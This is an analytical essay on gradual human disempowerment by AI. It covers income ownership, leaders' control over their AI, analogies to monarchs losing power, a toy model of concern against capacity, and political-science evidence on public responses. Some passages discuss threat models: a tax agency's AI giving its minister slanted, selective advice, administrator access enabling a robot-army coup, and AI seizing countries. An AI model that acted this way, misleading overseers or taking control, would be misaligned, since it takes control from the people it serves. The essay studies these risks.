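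Davidson can imagine coherent scenarios in which everyone is disempowered, but guesses that these are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This estimate is only relative. If extreme concentration had a 30% chance, for example, the disempowerment of everyone would have about a 3% chance, which is still high for something irreversible. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected that a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as the others, and Davidson qualified his claim.

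### Who would own the income

If AI did all the work, people would earn no wages. Davidson expects the income from that work to go to the owners of capital, who will be human.

Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income and returns on capital make up the other 40%. Everyone earns the same wage, but the richest tenth of people own 90% of the capital. The other nine-tenths then receive 58% of all income. If wages disappear and nobody redistributes anything, their share falls to 10%, even though humans as a group still receive all the income.

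AI systems might earn wages, but Davidson expects competition to push these down to roughly the cost of the computing power the systems run on, because companies can always make more copies. The systems would then have little to save. If they did earn more, governments could tax that income at over 50% and give the money to people. A commenter replied that corporations also face competition, yet some earn more than their costs and invest the surplus in lasting advantages.

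The law could also let AI systems build up wealth. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, proposes a kind of corporation run by AI. It accepts that successful ones would accumulate resources, and that AI might come to control much of the economy as a result. It suggests taxing these corporations and helping people who lose their jobs. It also expects people to keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, though these are among the powers they may be losing.

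Even human owners may have less control than they expect. Kulveit replied to Davidson that property rights seem stable in the United States and Britain but depend on state enforcement. A shareholder can demand a dividend only because a court will make the company pay. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. That is true, but today most people who lose their savings can still earn a wage.

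In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, but they largely missed out on the new wealth. Duvenaud believes they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. He sees a similar problem with AI companies, since ordinary people could not buy shares in Anthropic or xAI while both were privately held.

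This last point may support Davidson more than Duvenaud. A rule that keeps ordinary people from investing probably keeps AI systems out too, so the gains go to the few humans who are allowed to invest. Others could then find it hard to catch up with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for the research organisation Forethought, give a simple model of two economies that follow the same growth curve, one with a head start of c. At time t, the leader's size is e^((t + c)^n) and the follower's is e^(t^n).

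If n is 1, both grow at the same constant rate and the ratio of the leader's size to the follower's stays the same. If n is more than 1, growth keeps accelerating and the ratio rises. With n = 2 and c = 1, the leader is about 20 times larger at t = 1 and 148 times larger at t = 2. The ratio would not rise like this if growth stopped accelerating or the follower could copy the leader's technology.

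### Whether leaders would still control their AI

Davidson thinks people with formal power over a state will keep that power, because aligned AI would follow their orders. Kulveit expects an institution's AI to put the institution first, and questions whether formal power would still mean real power. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), Kulveit describes states and corporations as agents with their own goals.

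Suppose a minister asks a tax agency's AI system how to halve the agency's budget. A system that serves the agency could give many true reasons why the cut would fail and leave out the reasons it might work. The minister would still have the right to order the cut, but would depend on the agency's system to plan it.

Kulveit thinks the US government would face a dilemma. If its AI systems served the state in general, officials would end up approving decisions they had no real part in. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be turning from a republic into a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would fight that. Davidson asked why officials would not see the problem coming and change the systems' goals, and why AI that served the state would not pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people.

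Much depends on who can change those goals. The sociologist Max Weber distinguished the right to give an order from the probability that people will obey it. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents. In its account, the agents have no interest of their own in gaining authority, so any gap between formal authority and real control comes from the people who design and configure them. A president with the legal right to command an army of robots could still depend on a few engineers to make the robots obey.

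Duvenaud raises this possibility in the 80,000 Hours interview. Today, the leader of a coup has to persuade many commanders and soldiers, and anyone who hears a false claim on the radio can phone a soldier to check. With a robot army, someone with administrator access could take over without persuading anyone. That gives us good reason to doubt that current leaders would keep power. But the new ruler would still be human, so power would become even more concentrated.

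### Whether leaders would act on good advice

Davidson also expects leaders to have truthful AI advisers that would warn them if they were about to lose control. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies could all get this warning and still let it happen.

The comments on Davidson's notes suggest that leaders may ignore good advisers, since they already appoint bad ones and listen to them, or may understand good advice and choose short-term gains anyway. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author imagined someone accepting a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI do as it pleased with their domain afterwards. If enough people made this bargain, others might have to follow, because anyone who fell too far behind would have no influence later.

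Davidson thought the bargain made sense only if the AI was misaligned, since a leader with an aligned AI could hand over to a system that represented their interests. The co-author replied that people could face such trade-offs even with aligned AI. That seems right for a leader who cares little about what happens after their death, but it is less clear why a leader who does care would have to make a trade-off.

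### Whether leaders could agree

Leaders who wanted to keep control might still have to stop competing with one another. Davidson thinks this would be easier than most attempts at cooperation, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, governments can regulate the companies, and AI could help everyone negotiate.

Davidson compares the leaders' situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. If they expect to meet again, each can punish the other for cheating, which can make cooperation last. He adds that in the worst case, leaders could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then take control of whatever the systems had won.

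He also lists reasons why agreement might fail:

- The people who need to agree may number in the hundreds, including officials, company owners and senior staff at AI companies.
- They may not expect to die or suffer, so they have only weak selfish reasons to act.
- Some may refuse to deal with people who they think have done terrible things.
- They may be unable to check one another's promises. Before one country's AI can verify another's, it has to inspect the other system's code and training data. The second country may refuse because it has not verified the first country's AI and fears that it would leak secrets.

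The co-author added that even willing partners may disagree over how to divide the gains. Suppose two AI companies would save a total of $100 billion by slowing down together. The larger one wants $70 billion because it is giving up a bigger lead, and the smaller one insists on half. Their demands add up to $120 billion, so the deal fails, although almost any split would leave both better off.

The same co-author thinks the race to build AI already shows this kind of failure. The race is some evidence against Davidson, because its leaders are few and well aware of its dangers. But they do not yet have the advisers or means of verification he expects them to have.

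Davidson notes that democratic checks and balances also make it harder for elites to coordinate. Removing them could therefore make it easier for leaders to change course, but it would also give those leaders less reason to consider anyone else.

### How British monarchs lost their power

Kulveit and Duvenaud use the British monarchy to show that someone can keep a title and lose the power that came with it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. A president or chief executive might end up in the same position while AI systems governed.

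A commenter on Davidson's notes objected that kings did not lose their power smoothly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. His son regained the throne but had to accept more restrictions. James II defied Parliament again and lost the throne to William III, who gave up most royal powers. The American colonies later broke away in a violent revolution, and the French executed Louis XVI. By the time Parliament asked British kings to give up their remaining powers, the kings had good reason to agree. The commenter thought that in the closest AI equivalent, AI systems would seize some countries by force and others would surrender peacefully, which is much more like an ordinary takeover.

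Other monarchies also fell to force. In *The Future of Constitutional Monarchy*, Bogdanor (1997) attributes the disappearance of many European monarchies after the First World War mainly to military defeat and revolution. But those monarchs lost their thrones, so we can learn little from them about how a king becomes a figurehead while keeping his.

Britain's kings lost the daily powers of government over a long period. Malaysiakini's *Are we moving away from constitutional monarchy?*, an opinion piece, says the system took hundreds of years to develop, with the cabinet and Parliament exercising those powers in the 18th and 19th centuries. According to Mises Wire, a publication of the libertarian Mises Institute, early European kings had often governed in person, sitting in law courts, leading military campaigns and relying on promises between individuals. A king who decides cases himself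 is hard to bypass, but once officials decide them, he needs their cooperation.

The commenter also suggested that persuasion played a part, because most of the best writers were commoners and their arguments for giving people more power convinced some kings and aristocrats. AI systems that produced the most engaging culture might similarly persuade people to hand over power. The commenter doubted this would be as effective, because groups that favoured human control could use AI to make equally engaging material, even with far less money.

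Both sides are partly right. Force, or the fear of it, settled whether a king could overrule Parliament, while daily government passed to ministers more gradually. This supports Kulveit's claim that formal power can become empty of real control. It is weaker evidence that all humans could lose power, because the kings lost theirs to other people. AI systems would have to take those people's place, and well-aligned systems would not share a minister's ambitions.

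### Which problems a few people would correct

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that showing power is concentrated is not enough to show that disempowerment is permanent, because one must also explain why the available means of correction fail. If a few people keep control of AI, some of those means still work, since somebody can switch a system off or change its goals. Humanity can correct its course in that sense, but most people cannot do so themselves and have to hope that those who can will do it for them.

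The few people who keep the power to correct problems will sometimes use it for their own sake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* warns that several groups can lose control at once, and cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs. A fault in their services could disrupt many companies at the same time. Owners and government ministers would want it fixed, and everyone else would benefit.

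The few people who kept the power to correct AI would have less reason to fix a fault that harmed only people without power. A president whose AI system leaked military secrets would probably have it repaired at once. If a pension system wrongly refused thousands of claims, the president would lose nothing by leaving it alone, unless the pensioners could still vote, sue or cause trouble. Australian officials continued Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, after learning of its legal problems, even though its victims could do all three.

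The majority may have powerful allies while power is still becoming concentrated. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that the strongest objection to her own warnings is that almost everyone would lose, including some current elites and people at AI companies that have fallen behind. They would have a reason to resist and some means to do it. Hadshar still worries that economic losses would weaken resistance and that confusion would keep people from noticing what was happening, making it easier for a small group to seize power.

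A ruling few might also choose to share what they had. Davidson suggests that the state could tax AI to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new decision each year to redistribute money. They would still depend on the state to enforce their ownership, and if they had no leverage left, a later government could take the capital back.

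## A simple model of rising concern and falling capacity

As people lose influence to AI, they may become more determined to reverse the process but less able to do so. A single equation can combine both effects, including the resistance that Jedlička finds missing from forecasts. In this model, the outcome depends on how fast determination rises and ability falls. The version below uses invented numbers and is only an illustration.

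### The equation

Let D be the share of their influence that people have lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Suppose that:

- AI pushes D up by a constant amount p each year, as companies and governments replace people.
- Concern grows in proportion to the loss, so it equals D.
- Capacity to correct falls in proportion to the loss, so it equals 1 − D.
- People push D back down by concern times capacity, times a number a that stands for how effectively they turn the two into action.

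The rate at which D changes is then:

dD/dt = p − aD(1 − D)

The model multiplies concern by capacity because neither achieves anything alone. Correction is zero when D is 0, because people could act but see no reason to, and when D is 1, because they have every reason to act but no means. It is strongest at D = 0.5, where it equals a/4. If p is greater than a/4, correction can never keep up.

### One society with two possible outcomes

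If a = 0.4 and p = 0.064, then each year AI removes 6.4 percentage points of people's original influence, and correction can restore at most 10 points. Removal and correction balance when D(1 − D) = 0.16, so at D = 0.2 and D = 0.8.

If people respond from the beginning, the loss reaches 15% in about five years and levels off at 20%. This level is stable. If a recession raised the loss to 30%, correction would rise to 8.4 points a year, more than the pressure, and the loss would fall back toward 20%.

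The balance at 80% is unstable, which makes it the critical threshold in this example. Just above it, people are more worried than ever, but their capacity has fallen so far that correction no longer matches the pressure. The loss then grows until people have no influence left.

Some people expect visible harm to bring about its own correction, and they would be right about this society as long as it stayed below 80%. If it ever went above that level, its correctors would weaken until they could no longer cope, as others expect.

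### Starting late

Now suppose people do nothing for some years because they have not noticed the problem or are still arguing about it. The loss grows by a steady 6.4 points a year until they start to respond.

| Correction starts | Influence already lost | Correction per year at that point | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0% | 0 points | Loss levels off at 20% |
| After 10 years | 64% | 9.2 points | Loss falls back towards 20% |
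| After 13 years | 83% | 5.6 points | Loss becomes total around year 20 |

The deadline to start correcting is 12.5 years. People who start at year 10 succeed, although they need about 11 more years to get the loss down to 30%. People who start at year 13 only postpone total loss by about four years. The loss grows by 6.4 points between years 12 and 13, the same as in any other year, so no sudden change warns them of the deadline.

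We need evidence to know how long real publics take to respond, but the deadline also depends on the pressure. At twice the speed, people would have a little over six years before they passed 80%, but the threshold would not matter because no response could stop the loss at that speed.

### More pressure or less capacity

With p = 0.12, the pressure is greater than correction at its strongest, so the loss becomes total however early people respond. The loss grows by 12 points a year at first, but this slows to 2 points a year around year 13 as people become concerned. By then capacity is falling faster than concern is rising, so the loss speeds up again and becomes total around year 26. Someone looking at the trend around year 13 could reasonably conclude that correction was working.

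Pressure might also rise gradually as AI improves. At p = 0.09, the loss settles at 34% and the threshold falls to 66%. A war or financial crisis would then have to remove another 32 percentage points of influence to push society over the threshold, compared with 60 at p = 0.064. The two balance points meet at 50% when p reaches 0.1, and above that pressure no balance point exists. A society could therefore seem stable for years and then fail after a small further increase in pressure.

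The model's outcome also depends heavily on how much capacity people have at the start. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that models of the process wrongly assume society starts out healthy. It cites, for example, a rise in the share of US adults in the lowest literacy levels from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Literacy is only a rough guide to whether people can correct their institutions. But if people began with 60% of the capacity assumed above, correction would never exceed 6 points a year. That is less than the original pressure of 6.4 points, so even an immediate response would fail.

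### Putting a floor under capacity

In the model so far, capacity falls to zero as people lose their influence. But some capacity might survive, for example through legal rights that courts still enforce or AI tools that work for citizens. If this minimum is b, correction becomes aD(1 − D + b).

With b = 0.16 and the original pressure, the loss settles at 16% and the runaway point moves from 80% to 100%. People who started after 13 years would now recover, because correction would then be 10.9 points a year instead of 5.6.

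The floor works because it still provides 6.4 points of correction when people have lost everything else, which equals the pressure. In general, b has to be at least p/a to remove the threshold. At p = 0.12 that would take a floor of 0.3, but a floor of 0.16 would still help. The loss would settle at 39% as long as it stayed below a threshold of 77%, whereas without a floor correction could not stop it.

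A legal right counts towards the floor only if it keeps its force as people lose influence. If a government can ignore the courts once it no longer needs its citizens, the right to sue belongs in the part of capacity that shrinks.

### Published models with similar thresholds

Researchers have found the same pattern in models of individual skill. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models people who use AI instead of exploring a problem themselves. They may finish a task sooner but build less ability for the next one. The model has a stable state in which people keep high ability, another in which they have none, and an unstable threshold between them. Above a critical intensity of AI use, the high-ability state disappears, much as the balance at 20% does when p passes a/4.

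*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models what happens as people delegate more tasks to AI. People learn from the tasks they still do and forget how to do the ones they hand over. How fast they learn depends on the skill they already have, plus a small allowance for relearning from almost nothing. Raising this allowance from 0.01 to 0.25 cut the recovery time from 78 units to 28.

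This is a weaker floor than b because the equation multiplies learning by the share of tasks people still do, so the allowance has no effect if AI does every task. Training schemes and manuals can help people recover a skill only if they have a chance to practise it.

In simulations by Park and colleagues, skill collapsed when AI reached about 85% of human expert performance. Their equations alone put the tipping point at 100%, but random variation in the simulated population caused the collapse to happen earlier. Real societies are also subject to chance, so a threshold calculated for steady conditions may be too high.

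The agreement between these models is not strong evidence that real thresholds exist. Each model assumes that people need some of what they are losing to get it back, and a threshold readily follows from that assumption. Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports the rates at which skills decay in their model, but not the thresholds it predicts. They also hold AI's capability fixed and expect that letting it grow would probably bring dependence sooner.

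### Sahoo's simulation of government

In March 2026, Subramanyam Sahoo gave dates for a similar process in government. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* starts from policy myopia, the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower dangers. Sahoo thinks AI will make this worse in three ways.

AI systems that compete for attention will promote sudden, emotional events, and officials will spend money on whatever seems most urgent. This will wear down the staff who work on prevention. An economist who forecasts long-term risks, for instance, may leave an agency that keeps interrupting that work for emergencies. Meanwhile, the AI systems that allocate resources will keep following the values people originally gave them. By the time people want to change those values, their institutions may no longer be able to.

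In the simple model above, more concern means more correction, but in Sahoo's account, concern about one visible crisis after another uses up the capacity needed to deal with a slow loss of influence.

The main equation gives next year's capacity, C, from this year's:

C(next year) = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09u)

Here D is the share of decisions that officials delegate to AI, and u is 1 if people's capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. Delegation increases as AI draws more attention to crises and as capacity falls. Sahoo reports that capacity drops below the point of no return in 15 to 20 years without countermeasures, and in 25 to 35 years with standard ones, such as formal registers for challenging AI decisions. A chart in the same paper shows 18 and 25 years, each with a margin of a few years.

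These dates cannot count as a forecast, because the decline in capacity is built into the model. The equation has no term for hiring, training or reform, so capacity can only fall or stay the same, and it falls in every year in which officials delegate anything. Sahoo also reports that capacity would recover under a full set of reforms, including protected budgets for prevention, but the published equation cannot produce a recovery.

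The dates also depend on a threshold for which Sahoo gives no value. If AI made every decision from the start and people's capacity always went unused, that capacity would shrink by 17% a year, falling below half its starting level in year 4 and below 5% in year 17. Either level could be the point of no return, and the equation provides no basis for choosing between them.

The rates of 8% and 9% come from a list of studies, several of which do not support them:

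- Sahoo cites a 1989 book for an 8% annual loss of capability after the privatisation of UK prisons. According to HM Inspectorate of Prisons (2007), the first private prison in Europe did not open until April 1992.
- Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, are the source for a 10–15% monthly decline in people's ability to correct AI. They had online workers play a game in which they chose whether to trust an AI system's verdicts. In most versions the players improved with practice, and the study did not measure any monthly decline.
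- Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown (2009), in *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, are the source for skills fading by 10–20% a month. They argue against the idea that short-term memories fade simply because time passes.
- The source for losses when organisations change leaders is Leggett, in *Feeding the Beast*. Leggett's poster on that work argues that corporate capitalism may already be a dangerous superintelligence, and contains no data on changes of leadership.

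Sahoo tests the theory against US federal spending on prevention, which supposedly fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from about 86% of all federal spending to 52%. These figures cannot all be right. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Federal government expenditures* (2025) puts total outlays at about $2.7 trillion in 2007 and $6.7 trillion in 2024. Even allowing for inflation, prevention would be at most about 6% and 2% of the total. If prevention spending did fall, most of the decline could have happened without AI.

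Sahoo acknowledges that the rates are very uncertain. Other values put the point of no return anywhere from 8 to 50 years away, and Sahoo is reassured about the result because that point always arrives. But the model gives capacity no way to grow, so changing the rates could only change when the point arrives.

### What the evidence would have to show

Nobody can look up the real values of p and a. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar gap between what AI can do and what people can control, and point out that neither has an agreed measure. They add that a widening gap does not prove control is inadequate, since people may have started with more control than they needed. Likewise, a loss of influence does not prove that people have too little left. A single number also cannot fully describe that loss, because some people may lose far more than others. Evidence can still show which parts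 of the process move quickly.

It would help to know how fast concern responds. Jedlička suggests that protest movements can spread rapidly even when their causes grow slowly. Suppose concern rose with the square root of D, so that losing 4% of influence produced 20% of the maximum concern. With the original numbers, the loss would settle at about 3% instead of 20%, but the threshold would rise only from 80% to 82%. Quick concern therefore helps a lot early on but does little for people who have already lost most of their capacity.

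The result also depends on how fast competence, leverage and coordination each fall. If leverage declines while the other two hold steady, the original equation may be about right. But if correction needs both leverage and competence, and each falls in step with D, capacity becomes (1 − D)². Correction then peaks at 5.9 points a year, which is less than the pressure of 6.4, so the loss never levels off. Two declines that each look manageable could therefore together make correction fail.

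Recovery also depends on whether any capacity survives when people are no longer needed. If capacity had a floor slightly above 0.16, people in the original example could recover even after losing all their other influence. A court might provide part of that floor if officials still obeyed it after most of the people suing had lost their jobs.

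## Whether public concern rises with harm and moves policy

People can correct a gradual loss of influence only if their concern rises as the loss grows and governments act on that concern. Political scientists have studied both links for decades, mainly by looking at polls on public spending and at laws passed after disasters. Their findings give some support to the view that visible harm leads people to correct it, but most of the evidence is about things the public could see.

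### The public as a thermostat

A household thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting, and stops once the room is warm enough. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that the public responds to policy in much the same way. His model is:

R = P* − P

Here P is the amount of policy people get, P* is the amount they would like, and R is how much more they want. If R is negative, they want less.

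Suppose people want the government to employ 500 inspectors to check automated decisions, and it employs 300. R, the gap between the two, is 200, so polls show strong support for hiring more. If the government hires another 150, R falls to 50 and support drops, although people still want 500 inspectors. If a scandal then convinces them that the country needs 700, R rises to 250. Calls for action can therefore grow because policy weakens or because people decide they need a stronger policy.

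Few people could say how many billions they want a government to spend, so pollsters ask whether it spends too little, too much or about the right amount. Wlezien subtracted the percentage answering "too much" from the percentage answering "too little" to get net support for more spending. Between 1977 and 1991, a 1% rise in the money the US Congress set aside for defence reduced net support for more defence spending by about 2.7 percentage points.

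He also measured how threatened Americans felt, using the percentage who disliked the Soviet Union minus the percentage who liked it. When this figure rose by 10 points, net support for defence spending rose by almost 7 points that year and another 6 the next. This is closer to what correcting AI would need, because a growing danger made people want more protection even if policy stayed the same. But the Soviet Union was a familiar adversary that politicians and newspapers discussed constantly.

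The response was much weaker for social programmes. A 1% rise in total social spending reduced net support by 0.18 points, and welfare was the only programme whose own budget had a reliable effect. Wlezien found no reliable response on crime, foreign aid or space exploration, and suggested that people took in little information about policy in those areas.

### How closely people follow policy

*Degrees of Democracy* (Soroka and Wlezien, 2004) compared the United States, Britain and Canada. The British public responded most strongly to changes in spending. A rise of £1 billion in defence spending, or about 4%, reduced net support by 15 points, and people reacted separately to spending on health and on education. Americans reacted to welfare spending in particular, but on education and the environment they responded only to the general level of social spending. Canadians also responded mostly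 to the general level.

Soroka and Wlezien had expected these differences because Canada and the United States divide power between national and regional governments, which makes it harder to tell what "the government" is doing. Gradual disempowerment could be even harder to follow, since it might result from thousands of separate decisions by companies, public agencies and consumers.

A newer American study also suggests that people don't follow policy in much detail. *What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) examined opinion on education, health, welfare and the environment from 1973 to 2019. People responded to total social spending and to the president's party, but they generally didn't respond to policy in each area. If voters don't notice changes in the education budget, they are unlikely to notice that a benefits office now lets software decide 80% of claims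 instead of 60%.

A rough signal may still be enough for the public to respond. In the Niskanen Center podcast *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Soroka and Wlezien reported that television and newspaper coverage gives a good indication of which way national policy is heading. The public picks this up, including people who pay little attention to politics. The response therefore depends on journalists, who are among the correctors that AI might weaken.

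Governments also have to act on what the public wants. *Beyond the Thermostat* (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, 2018) summarises Soroka and Wlezien's later work as showing that citizens in all three countries ask for change and get it. Wlezien was more cautious in his original paper. American opinion became more conservative through the 1970s and more liberal through the 1980s, and he pointed out that such long swings would not occur if policymakers responded only to public preferences.

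A thermostat works because it can switch on the heating. Elections give voters a similar connection to government, and Soroka and Wlezien note that governments have less reason to respond to voters if they face little political competition. If leaders could ignore voters without losing office, public demand for more policy (R) could keep rising with no effect on policy itself (P).

### Issues the parties do not fight over

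The thermostat also fails on some issues even when elections work. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, doubt that most people know much about budgets. They think people rely on two simpler facts: which party holds the White House, and whether that party usually wants more or less government.

*Beyond the Thermostat*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers, gives an example of how this could work. Suppose a third of voters want more government than either party offers, a third want less than either, and the rest want an amount between the two. Under a Democratic president, only the first third ask for more. When a Republican takes over, the middle third join them, so the share asking for more rises from 33% to 67% even though no one has changed how much government they want.

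This shortcut helps only when the parties regularly take opposite sides. Coggins and colleagues tested 21 long-running partisan issues and found that opinion moved away from the president's party on 20 of them, with a statistically significant move on about half of those. They found no significant move away on any of the ten issues they tested where the parties disagree only occasionally. On two of these, space spending and science and technology, opinion if anything moved slightly towards the president's party.

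AI policy may therefore produce a dependable thermostatic response only if it becomes a lasting partisan issue. But once a party known for regulating AI took office, many voters would assume that regulation was growing and stop asking for more, even if Congress had passed nothing. If people kept losing influence under both parties, the public would resist only while the other party was in office.

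Opinion on a few issues has moved steadily in one direction instead. Atkinson and colleagues found this for the rights of racial minorities, women and gay Americans. They attribute the shifts to people changing their minds, often because of social movements, and to younger generations replacing older ones. This is an encouraging precedent for concern about AI, because support for these rights did not fall whenever the presidency changed hands. But the shifts took decades, and generational change could also make correction harder, since people who grow up with AI making most official decisions may see nothing unusual in it.

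### Disasters that change policy

A disaster can get attention much faster. In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" for a crisis or powerful symbol that draws attention to a neglected problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Thomas Birkland later made the idea more precise. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes or reveals harm to a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He called it "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention it will get.

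The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills. School shootings also get enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to the intensity of the conflict, since each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to crowd out the other's.

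Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. One difference was who had organised before the event. Scientists and engineers had already organised around earthquakes, and could use each new one to argue for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group for a long time, and Congress tended to respond with relief for victims.

An organised constituency can supply a worked-out remedy while people are paying attention, and keep pressing for it afterwards. This matters because, on Kingdon's account, advocates usually already have a favoured policy and wait for a problem that will get it a hearing. In Michigan, the union and legal non-profit that helped sue over false fraud accusations already existed when the software behind them went wrong. Without such organisations, public alarm about lost influence might produce a lot of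 discussion but few laws.

Gradual disempowerment might never produce a disaster like the Exxon Valdez spill, but policy may still change. Research cited by DeLeo and colleagues suggests that a single disaster is rarely enough, and that policy tends to change after people have accumulated experience of a problem. Many smaller AI failures could provide that experience.

But a failure also influences which remedy people ask for. If a hospital's AI system missed a dangerous illness, patients would want a more accurate system. The hospital could satisfy them by buying one, and might then feel safe employing fewer doctors. The public would have noticed a harm and got it corrected, but people would have even less influence over medicine.

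### When interest fades

In a 1972 article on environmental policy, Anthony Downs described what he called the issue-attention cycle. As *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists them, its stages are:

1. A problem exists, but most of the public has not noticed it.
2. People discover it with alarm and are enthusiastic about solving it.
3. They realise how much real progress would cost.
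4. Their interest gradually declines.
5. The issue gets little attention, though some of what people did about it remains.

Interest fades partly because a serious remedy would require sacrifices from large groups. According to ARRC's *The Issue-Attention Cycle*, which applies Downs's idea to climate change, Downs thought some people become discouraged, others avoid the subject because it feels threatening, and others get bored.

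Efforts to limit people's dependence on AI seem especially vulnerable to this. People would have to give up services that were cheaper or better than the human alternative, and this would get harder as offices lost the staff who could take the work back. If concern took ten years to develop, voters would reach the third stage when the dependence was hardest to reverse.

Public concern can have lasting effects even when it is brief. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* found that governments are busiest creating and reorganising public bodies during the peak of public concern or just after it. The new institutions and programmes can outlast that concern, and issues that have already gained and lost public attention regain it more easily. A few months of alarm about automated decisions could create an inspectorate that operated for decades, if it kept its staff and powers.

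### Slow problems without a disaster

Some slow problems get attention without a disaster because officials monitor data on them. DeLeo and colleagues classify crises by how quickly the evidence builds and how long the effects last. The outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in the 2000s built gradually and lasted for years. It never became a pandemic, but it gave American policymakers time to reconsider how public agencies handle health emergencies and who would be liable for harm from vaccines.

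Government preparation for bird flu is probably the best precedent for a response to gradual disempowerment. It shows that governments can prepare for a danger before most people have suffered from it. But people understood why a deadly virus mattered, and doctors and health agencies could count cases, whereas there is no accepted measure of how much influence people have lost.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes six phases in the emergence of a type of AI incident, similar to the phases of an epidemic, and matches them with policies such as early-warning monitoring, compulsory reporting and audits. A type of incident can return to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working. This framework could help governments respond to repeated failures before one becomes a scandal. It would miss people's loss of influence if every system worked as intended, because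 there would be no incident to report.

Even when harm moves policy, governments may provide relief without preventing the harm from recurring. The US Congress passed eleven laws in response to COVID-19 by the third quarter of 2020, including one that provided $2 trillion in economic relief. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws tried to reduce the immediate harm but did not change institutions to prevent another pandemic. They wrote during the crisis, so later reforms could have done more. But a government facing mass unemployment from AI might also start with relief, and relief alone would not give people back their leverage.

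### Whether people notice lost influence

The thermostatic model can also describe people's influence over their institutions. Let P be how much influence they have, on a scale from 0 to 100, and P* how much they want. If P falls from 80 to 60 while P* stays at 80, R rises from 0 to 20 and people demand more influence. But if they get used to the change and P* also falls to 60, R stays at zero and they don't complain, even though they have lost a quarter of their influence. *Memetic Capture* raises this possibility for culture, and prosperity might similarly reduce how much political influence people want.

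Some evidence suggests that people notice political losses and that their desire for a say does not simply shrink to match what they have. In the Niskanen Center's *Does the Public Respond to Threats to Democracy?*, the political scientist Christopher Claassen reported that people around the world become more supportive of democracy when it declines and less supportive when it advances.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that people would drift into powerlessness without objecting. But journalists can report that a government has banned a party or postponed an election. In gradual disempowerment, people might keep all their formal rights and elections might take place on time, while the winners rely on AI systems for nearly every decision. Opinion polls can't yet show whether people would regard that as a decline in democracy.

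Studies of opinion on AI often don't ask about loss of influence. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people whether AI would affect them personally in a particular area, and whether the effect would be positive or negative. Someone who expected better medical care could truthfully answer "always positive" while losing any say in how hospitals worked. The survey came closer to measuring concern about influence when it asked people to choose between regulations, because some of the proposals came from government authorities and others from technology firms.

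*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses research on focusing events to study public discussion of ChatGPT. A chatbot's launch can be as sudden and widely known as a disaster, but it mainly draws attention to what the technology can do. People may begin to worry about their jobs or their children's schoolwork without asking who will control the institutions that use it.

### Jobs and services as warning signs

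The best reply to these doubts is that people can respond to a loss of influence without noticing it directly. They will notice when an employer dismisses them, an office closes, or nobody at a benefits agency can explain a refusal. If these harms occur together with a loss of influence, people can treat them as warnings and act on them, even if they have never heard of gradual disempowerment. For example, voters who demand a human caseworker because they hate dealing with a chatbot also help keep caseworkers in a position to object.

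How well public concern corrects disempowerment depends on the remedy. Suppose AI replaces 1,000 workers in a town, and they protest. If the government requires employers to keep some of them, those workers keep a wage and the ability to strike. If it instead pays all 1,000 their former wages, they have no lost income to protest about, but they can no longer strike and they depend on the state for their income. The second remedy could be kinder and more popular, but it would end the protests that warned of a problem without restoring the workers' influence.

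Jobs and services are therefore least useful as warnings when disempowerment is only relative. To detect that kind of loss, a government would have to measure it separately. For instance, it could publish how many automated decisions its staff reviewed each year, how many they overturned, and how long an office could keep running with the software switched off.

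## How the public and lawmakers have responded to AI so far

Events since 2023 provide a partial test of whether public concern about AI grows with its effects, and whether governments then act. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where pollsters have repeated the same questions and voters recently had a chance to act on their views.

### Concern jumped in 2023 and then levelled off

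Pew Research Center has asked American adults the same basic question six times since 2021: does "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" make them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? The latest survey, *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), questioned 3,488 people and has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

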